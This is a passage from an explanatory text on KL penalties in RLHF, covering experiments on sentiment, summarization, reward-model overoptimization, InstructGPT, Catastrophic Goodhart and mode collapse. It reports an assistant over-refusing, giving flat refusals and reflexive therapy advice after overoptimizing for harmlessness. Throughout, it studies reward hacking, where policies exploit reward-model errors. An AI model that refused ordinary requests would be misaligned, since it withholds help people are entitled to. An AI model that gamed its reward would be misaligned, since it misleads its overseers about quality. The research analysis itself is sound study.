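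Without the penalty, the policy learned stock phrases of praise and used them whatever the review was about, rather than producing gibberish like that of 2019. It continued a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame* with "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies! I highly recommend these movies!" This resembles the fixation on wedding parties but is more repetitive. The policy trained with the penalty showed a milder form of the same behavior and ended its continuation by urging people to buy the DVD.

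This policy may have stayed readable for several reasons. A score between 0 and 1 can rise little beyond what ordinary praise earns, whereas log odds can keep rising. The classifier was scoring film reviews, the kind of text it had been trained on. Training was also short, at 64,000 steps, which is only about 1,300 continuations if each step is one token, as in the paper's description of the task. The program sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, which ruled out the strangest strings.

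Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested their own algorithm, which blocks tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns low probability. With the KL penalty, it performed about as well as PPO, scoring 0.611 for sentiment with a perplexity of 33.8. Without the penalty, its sentiment score rose to 0.858 and its perplexity to 41.4. Blocking unlikely tokens therefore did not replace the penalty, probably because the recent copy drifts away from the original model along with the policy.

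The penalty also did not guarantee natural text by itself. In the main experiments, rewards counted for slightly less the further away they were. When the researchers removed this discount, as in the 2019 experiments, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0 even with the penalty, while sentiment reached only 0.651. The text lost almost as much naturalness as it did without the penalty, and sentiment improved much less.

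The comparison also doesn't show whether the penalty is better than training less. The unpenalized policy had moved much further from the reference model by the end, and an earlier version might have looked much like the penalized one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. Testing this requires comparing policies at the same divergence.

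### Reward at equal divergence

Rafailov and colleagues made this kind of comparison between DPO and PPO. They used a larger GPT-2 and a larger classifier because the usual GPT-2 generated poor text and the usual classifier gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. The fine-tuned model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. The classifier then labeled the more positive text in each of the six possible pairs per opening, which produced 150,000 simulated preferences.

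The team then trained 22 policies with various methods and settings. The PPO runs had KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs had β values from 0.05 to 5. After every 100 training steps, the researchers measured each policy's average reward and its divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against divergence gives each method's *frontier*, the highest reward it achieves at each divergence.

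DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat versions of PPO that received the classifier's exact score, though DPO was trained only on which text in each pair was better. An inaccurate reward model therefore cannot explain PPO's lower reward. Both methods have the same optimum, π*, so they must differ in how closely they approach it. In the Bayesian reading, PPO had the right target but did the inference badly, as in the 2019 experiments.

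The result depends on how well the team tuned PPO, though they did test two implementations with the exact score and adjusted one to improve its performance. Short film reviews with a small model are also an easy case for DPO, because 150,000 preferences cover the likely continuations quite densely.

### Changes inside the model

A policy's behaviour can change considerably while its weights, or parameters, barely change. Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, trained a GPT-2 model on the film-review task and compared its weights before and after. The average sentiment of its responses rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Yet almost all the weights they compared had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, so their direction had turned by about one degree or less.

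They also looked for parts of the network that promote negative words. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of stored vectors, and each vector makes certain words more likely when it is active. One in layer 7, for instance, promoted "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" both before and after training. Training changed how strongly the network used such vectors. Overall, the layers promoted negative words less, although a few of the negative vectors became more active.

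Training had thus made the model less likely to express negative sentiment without removing its ability to do so. This fits the formula for the best policy, which makes negative reviews less likely but never impossible. The fit is loose because the formula describes outputs, and many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs.

Anand and Getzen attribute the small changes in the weights to PPO's limit on each update. But that limit resets with every batch, so it doesn't cap the total change. The KL penalty, a low learning rate or short training could be just as responsible, and the study had no run without the penalty for comparison. The study does show that the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. The KL penalty acts on the output probabilities, and turning the weights by one degree can shift these enough to make the difference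 between a bad review and a good one.

### When the classifier counts as the truth

Film reviews are convenient because the true reward is known, but it is known only because the researchers defined it as the classifier's score. In the comparison between DPO and PPO, the same classifier labelled the preferences and graded the results, so a policy that exploited a flaw in the classifier would have received a higher grade.

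Overoptimization means that true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. A chart that uses the same score for both cannot show this. On such a chart, OpenAI's gibberish run would have looked like the most successful policy, with a score of +8.0 but a large KL divergence. The frontier is a fair test of an optimizer because it shows how efficiently a method raises a given score. It does not show whether the score still reflects quality at 12 nats, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization would appear in DPO.

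Ramamurthy and colleagues came closer to testing this. Besides adding human ratings, they trained some policies on a weaker classifier, which had learned from 2,000 labelled reviews instead of 20,000. They then graded those policies with the full classifier. With the KL penalty, the policies scored almost as high on sentiment as those trained on the full classifier (0.598 compared with 0.605), but their perplexity was higher (35.9 compared with 33.5).

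That is mildly reassuring about small errors in a reward. But the two classifiers were of the same kind and were trained on the same reviews, so they probably overrated many of the same texts. Finding their shared mistakes requires a judge that makes different ones.

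## From sentiment scores to learned human preferences

A reward model trained on people's choices learns their mistakes, which differ from a sentiment classifier's. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in the other half of their 2019 paper, when they trained GPT-2 to write summaries. They used the same method as for positive continuations, with more human labels and the KL penalty on. The summaries were fluent and mostly accurate, and labelers preferred them to summaries written by people, but the policy had mainly learned to copy from the source text.

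### Summaries that copied

The team used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short highlights from the news sites, and TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. For each dataset, the main model learned from 60,000 human choices, and labelers kept judging new samples during training.

The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts (TL;DR) and 98% of the time on news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But a program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained models on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

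Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some sentences before this training, and those sentences were usually true, so the labelers' choices reinforced the habit. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for TL;DR and 29 for CNN/Daily Mail. Another model, which learned from human-written summaries before learning from human choices, copied whole sentences 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Only 11 and 20 of its summaries, respectively, were accurate, because it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

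That doesn't explain why the human-written summaries lost so heavily. The second explanation is that labelers could get through comparisons very quickly by only checking for sentences copied from the source, without judging whether the summary was any good. Collecting labels during training made this hard to catch. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model.

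The KL penalty offered little protection. Before training, GPT-2 started 10.4% of its news summaries with the article's first three words. A policy that always started this way, but otherwise wrote as GPT-2 would in those cases, would have a divergence of only

ln(1 / 0.104) ≈ 2.3 nats.

At the β of 0.1 the team used for news, the penalty would be 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation of the reward. A larger β would have discouraged copying, but also every other change, so it could not have corrected the flaw in the labels.

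### Better labels

A largely overlapping team at OpenAI then tried to fix the problems with the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in batches instead of continuously. They sent labelers a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, trained a policy against that fixed reward model, and repeated the process when they needed more data.

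The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. New labelers completed paid training, in which the researchers explained some of their own choices. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst. Before reading a Reddit post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

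In a sample of two-way comparisons, where random choices would agree 50% of the time, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, labelers had agreed with researchers on 46% of four-way TL;DR comparisons, while researchers had agreed with one another on roughly 60%.

The new policies had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and started from models trained on human-written summaries. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The figure for the larger policy was about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for summary length.

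The copying largely disappeared. The larger policy's word-pair overlap with the post was 46.0%, compared with 48.9% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation. Better labels may not be the only reason, since the 2019 model that started from human-written summaries also copied much less.

The new labelers' ratings also cast some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. They too preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, rating the sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which the ratings differed by at least three points. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were the news sites' own highlights, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reasons for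 preferring copied sentences when they judged news summaries.

On Reddit posts, by contrast, the 2019 labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, whereas the 2020 labelers rated copied sentences poorly. The 2020 team had filtered the posts and summaries, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a large reversal suggests that the earlier labelers had rewarded copying for its own sake.

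### Predicted and actual preference

Even with better labels, the reward model was reliable only up to a point. Using an earlier version of it, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. At first, the summaries improved. With further optimization, the reward model predicted that people would like them even more, but people liked them less.

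Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. The most heavily optimized policy reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, this means a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

Stiennon and colleagues printed some of that policy's summaries in an appendix. The summary of a post about a tenant's broken fridge included the line "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then described the effects as "both financially and relationally" negative, demanded change with a string of swear words, and ended with "pls halp". The policy summarized posts about an unproductive colleague, a roommate who pocketed rent and a person putting off gymnastics in almost the same way.

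These summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about, whereas the gibberish from the 2019 sentiment run was identical for every prompt. The reward model had learned to compare a summary with its post, so the policy had to keep some of the post's content. The reward model was much less reliable at judging the strange wording around that content, which labelers had probably never seen.

Some features of the template resemble biases that the researchers measured. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger final reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The smaller final model gave summaries of embarrassing stories a higher score about two-thirds of the time when researchers added "What should I do?", even though the people telling the stories weren't asking for advice. Most of the training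 posts were about relationships, and many of the people who wrote those were asking for advice. "Pls halp" may be an exaggerated form of the same pattern.

### Preferences and optimization as separate ideas

This research arguably combines two nearly unrelated ideas: learning what people prefer, and using reinforcement learning to raise a score for a whole text. Reinforcement learning can use any score, as the earlier experiments with the review classifier showed, and DPO trains a policy on preferences without reinforcement learning. When the combined system beats a model trained by imitation, it isn't obvious which idea explains the improvement.

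The comparison with imitation also omits an important alternative. Instead of spending thousands of hours comparing summaries, the labelers could have written excellent ones for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but couldn't afford the experiment.

Two results partly separate the effect of learned preferences from that of reinforcement learning. Both involve *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n texts and keeps the one with the highest score, without any further training. When the score was ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when it was a learned reward model. The selection method was the same, so the improvement came from the learned preferences. At equal average reward, people judged summaries from best-of-n sampling and PPO to be about equally good. This suggests that reinforcement learning added little quality, although it avoids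 generating many candidates for every answer.

The preferences therefore seem to deserve most of the credit. But the two ideas become closely connected under strong optimization, because the policy changes and produces text that labelers haven't judged. The final reward models learned partly from more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries by policies trained on an earlier reward model. The most useful labels depend on what the policy has learned to write, and they in turn affect how far it can safely move.

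### A reward model in place of people

Measuring that limit with human judgments is expensive, because detecting small differences in quality takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score, which they called the *gold* reward, as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

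The experiment had three steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to instructions, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these labels.
3. The researchers optimized answers against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and measured the gold reward along the way.

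They used both best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, since doubling a small change in the policy quadruples it. Gao and colleagues therefore described their results in terms of d, the square root of the divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well, with the starting policy's average set to zero:

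- best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, a determines the initial gain and b determines how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats. At 25 nats, the answers are no better than before optimization.

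The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. It returns to zero at e times the distance where it peaks, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve reaches its peak of about 1.8 at 20 nats, and the gain disappears at about 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be correct very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

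### Why the gold reward falls

Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then favours high gold reward and high noise equally. Each 2-point rise in the proxy reward brings a 1-point rise in the gold reward on average, so stronger selection would not make the gold reward fall.

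Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra words stop helping. They linked this kind of error to b, and ordinary noise to the difference between the initial gains in proxy and gold reward.

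Larger reward models had a smaller coefficient b, so the gold reward reached a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the reward model's size, so larger models gave about the same initial gain and were mainly harder to exploit.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not.

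A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But both peaked at almost the same divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so much larger policies could behave differently.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of collecting new labels during training. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh reward model and the same constants each time. Adding up the rounds gives

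R(d) = d (a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra term, b d ln k, comes from restarting before the reward model's errors have grown too large. Gao and colleagues warned that this cannot continue for arbitrarily many rounds, and they had not tested the assumption that the constants stay the same.

### What the penalty did to the gold reward

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward at a given divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a lower divergence, as if training had stopped sooner.

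In this experiment, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence. That is consistent with the formula for π*, which gives the highest proxy reward available at its divergence. But the gold reward didn't increase with it, so the gap between the two grew.

The film-review experiments with and without a penalty lacked this comparison. In it, the penalty had no advantage over stopping at the right time. Drift could still do harm, since policies that moved too far lost gold reward. Both approaches require knowing where gold reward peaks, which the proxy reward doesn't show because it keeps rising past that point.

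The finding comes from one size of policy and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warned that it could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift in runs without a penalty, so an optimizer with a looser limit might benefit more from an explicit penalty.

A more basic limitation is that the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want. If the gold model had rewarded copying, as the 2019 labelers did, a policy that copied everything would have received a high gold reward. Gao and colleagues identified this second source of overoptimization as the main thing their study left out.

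### Tests in 2024 and 2026

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The same rise and fall therefore appeared with DPO, but the results don't establish that this formula is the right one.

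Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root limit from the earlier bell-curve example. The part with M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

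If K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about ln 2 (0.69 nats) of extra divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. This 500-fold increase in M raised √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. A line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, which was not significantly worse, but a line in √M explained only 80.3%. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

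These results refine the 2022 study but share its main limitation, because a model again produced the gold labels. The researchers also used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates π*. They did not train any policies, so they could not check whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining term

By the time Gao and colleagues published their measurements, OpenAI had moved from summarization to following general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. It then trained the policy using PPO, with a KL penalty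 on every token for diverging from the model trained by imitation. The penalty's stated purpose was to reduce overoptimization.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training made the models worse at some other tasks, including answering questions about a passage, choosing sensible endings and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax".

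To reduce it, they added ordinary pretraining to the objective:

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(t).

The first average is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second is over texts t from the pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. Adding the second average greatly reduced the drops in performance on the other tasks, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

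The form of the two terms suggests that the KL penalty wasn't enough partly because it measures drift only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If few of those prompts ask for translations from French, the policy can get worse at them with little effect on the penalty. The reference model had also already moved away from GPT-3 by learning from the contractors' examples. The pretraining term is computed on a much broader range of text. Like ordinary supervised training, it penalizes divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty, so the policy is penalized heavily if it forgets how to predict some of that text.

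The team also addressed a weakness in the 2019 evaluation, in which the same workforce trained and judged the models. New labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. The policy hadn't merely learned the habits of particular people, but the new labelers came from the same vendors, so they could still have shared broader habits with the original group.

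### Anthropic's much smaller penalty

Anthropic trained its assistant in a similar way, but with almost no KL penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues report a β of only 0.001 and add that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually stayed below 0.1.

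A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. By comparison, the smaller summarization policy from 2020 had a β of 0.05 and a divergence of 18 nats, giving a penalty of 0.9, or a preference of 71% to 29% on the same scale. Anthropic's policy could therefore move much further for a small improvement in predicted preference.

The team tried to keep the reward model accurate instead of relying on the penalty. It collected fresh human feedback and updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week. It also tested for overoptimization by splitting the human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. The policy learned from one model, and the other scored its answers. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the first.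 Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test can miss errors that both models share, and shared errors are likely when both models learn from the same labelers.

Some of the assistant's problems came from how Anthropic collected its labels. Earlier versions gave the same exaggerated answers to almost any sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses. This helped them find the model's weaknesses, but the model had little chance to learn a more thoughtful response, such as explaining why a request was harmful. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well, so the policy became overoptimized for harmlessness while its helpfulness still had room to improve.

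## Where the KL penalty fails and where it has been dropped

Anthropic's tiny KL penalty could do little to contain errors in its reward model. Even a much stronger penalty would not help with some kinds of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming any more useful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

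### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one useless output a reward of 10<sup>6</sup>, and the reference model writes that output with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains 1,000 points of average reward. Its divergence is

0.001 × ln(10<sup>−3</sup> / 10<sup>−12</sup>) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

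A model can give users the same answers as before 99.9% of the time and a useless answer otherwise, yet have a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original model. That is one five-hundredth of the 10-nat target in OpenAI's 2019 sentiment experiment.

A single faulty output can raise the average reward only so much, because its reward is finite. But under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so there is always a higher reward that is not much rarer. The proof by Kwa and colleagues raises the total probability of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 when the probability of exceeding t is t<sup>−3</sup> (a heavy tail) and when it is e<sup>−t</sup> (a light one).

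| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires less and less divergence as t increases. With the light tail, the required divergence stays near 10 nats, and the smallest divergence that can gain 10 points is about 7.6 nats. A limit on divergence therefore also limits the reward if the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality rises without limit as β shrinks.

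The low-divergence policy in the example is not the best one under the usual penalty. At β = 1, the penalty would subtract only 27.6 points from the million earned by always writing the faulty output, so the best policy would write almost nothing else. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are also concerned about a fixed KL target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. A policy that has reached its target can still raise its reward by finding more extreme errors, and it can stay within the target by giving up quality.

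The researchers checked whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model, Starling, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33. But Llama would write this string with a probability of about e<sup>−1340</sup>. A model that wrote it 1% of the time, and otherwise wrote like Llama, would raise its average reward by about 0.02 points but add 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

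Both reward models therefore looked light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings. Light-tailed rewards are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall during training, which light tails do not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reason is that errors and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Strong selection then picks middling outputs with large errors, and average quality rises by no more than one standard deviation. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

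### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is lenient towards rare outputs because it averages the logarithm of a probability ratio. In the example, the policy writes the faulty output a billion times as often as the reference model does, but the logarithm of a billion is only 20.7. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed using the *chi-squared divergence* instead, which averages the ratio itself:

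χ²(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) ( π(y) / ρ(y) − 1 ).

For the policy that writes the faulty output once in 1,000 times, this comes to about 10<sup>6</sup>.

The proposal follows from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the outputs of a base policy, such as the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. OpenAI's sign error would not count under this definition, because a reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy.

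Write c for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of the proxy reward, both measured over the base policy's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward has not fallen as long as

gain in proxy reward ≥ σ √(1 − c²) × √χ².

Suppose the faulty output is of average quality, and the proxy is exact for every other output, with a standard deviation of 1. The error adds 10<sup>−12</sup> × (10<sup>6</sup>)² = 1 to the variance of the proxy, so σ is √2 and c is 1/√2. The factor in front of √χ² is then 1, and √χ² is 1,000, so the penalty is 1,000. This exactly cancels the policy's gain of 1,000 points, as it should, because the policy is no better than the reference model.

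However, the calculation depends on an output that nobody will sample. In a million ordinary outputs, the proxy and the true reward would look identical, and the formula would give a penalty of zero. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights for each penalty and reported the best result.

The RLHF experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared, so the chi-squared scores were steadier but not clearly higher.

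The study found larger differences in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in each dose eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the choice of dose did not improve on the base policy (−73.4 compared with −72.6, where higher is better). A KL penalty that also compared the resulting glucose levels reached −48.9, and the chi-squared version reached −47.6. The results therefore depended much more on what the penalty compared than on which divergence it used. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the same distinction to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. For a single answer to a prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

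### A best policy with little variety

A KL-penalized objective can also favour a narrow range of outputs when the reward is accurate. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed this using the formula for the best policy. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two good answers, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the value Anthropic used, the best policy prefers the higher-scoring answer by a factor of

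e<sup>0.1 / 0.001</sup> = e<sup>100</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>.

A perfect optimizer would therefore give the same answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The two results are compatible because a probability of 10<sup>−43</sup> is nonzero but too small for anyone to ever see that answer.

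A different problem arises when correct answers earn equal rewards. If the reference model writes one correct solution to a mathematics problem 30% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, the best policy still writes the first 100 times as often as the second, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By a less demanding standard, the policy has not collapsed, because its correct answers are as varied as the reference model's.

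In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) presents the reference model with all wrong answers filtered out as the ideal result for pass-or-fail rewards. The best policy approaches this ideal as β, the weight of the KL penalty, shrinks. Without any KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer has the same average reward as this varied one, so the reward doesn't favor variety.

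Real networks may not reach the ideal, because repeating one correct answer is much easier than reproducing the right mixture of correct answers. Dymetman demonstrated this with a tiny model that generated strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and chose each symbol based only on the previous one. The nine strings whose first and last symbols matched were correct. At β = 0.2, 97% of the model's output consisted of 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 97% was 000 alone.

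More varied policies were possible under the same restriction, but they were less accurate. The policy that best covered the nine correct strings produced a correct one only about 39% of the time. Large language models condition on all the preceding text, so the example may exaggerate the difficulty. But Dymetman reports that even a version that conditioned on both earlier symbols collapsed when β was small.

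GX-Chen and colleagues proposed changing the reward. Their method sets a quality threshold and gives rarer outputs above it a higher reward, just enough to cancel their lower probability under the reference model, so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. In tests on language models and molecule generators, the method increased variety without reducing quality.

The method needs a reward that the developer can trust. In the earlier example of plain stories, weddings and gibberish, the ordinary KL penalty at β = 1 kept the gibberish, which the reward overrated, to one continuation in a billion. With a threshold of 3, the method would raise gibberish to about 41% of continuations, because it would no longer penalize gibberish for being rare.

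Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, an effect that the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) partly blames the usual direction of KL divergence and recommends other divergence measures. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction was not enough by itself to preserve variety.

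### Rewards from a checker

Models trained to solve mathematics and programming problems often receive pass-or-fail rewards. A program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*, and training on it often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This variant of PPO generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version includes a KL penalty.

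*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and several universities, removed the KL penalty. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Three features of this kind of training make the penalty less attractive than in RLHF.

The checker does not depend on the reference model's style. A final answer of 42 is right or wrong whatever text precedes it, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only near its training data. The reward also has an upper limit, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. Writing any particular output once in 1,000 times can raise DAPO's average reward by at most 0.002.

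Developers also want the policy to move away from the reference model. The DAPO team argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. Dymetman's formulas show when a penalty would limit learning. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy's odds of being correct are the reference model's odds multiplied by e<sup>1/β</sup>. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, but almost every time at β = 0.04.

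A weak penalty therefore does not prevent an ideal optimizer from learning difficult problems. In practice, a model may have to change its way of reasoning before it gets more answers right, and the penalty applies to those changes from the start. The same β also has different effects on different problems. For the best policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

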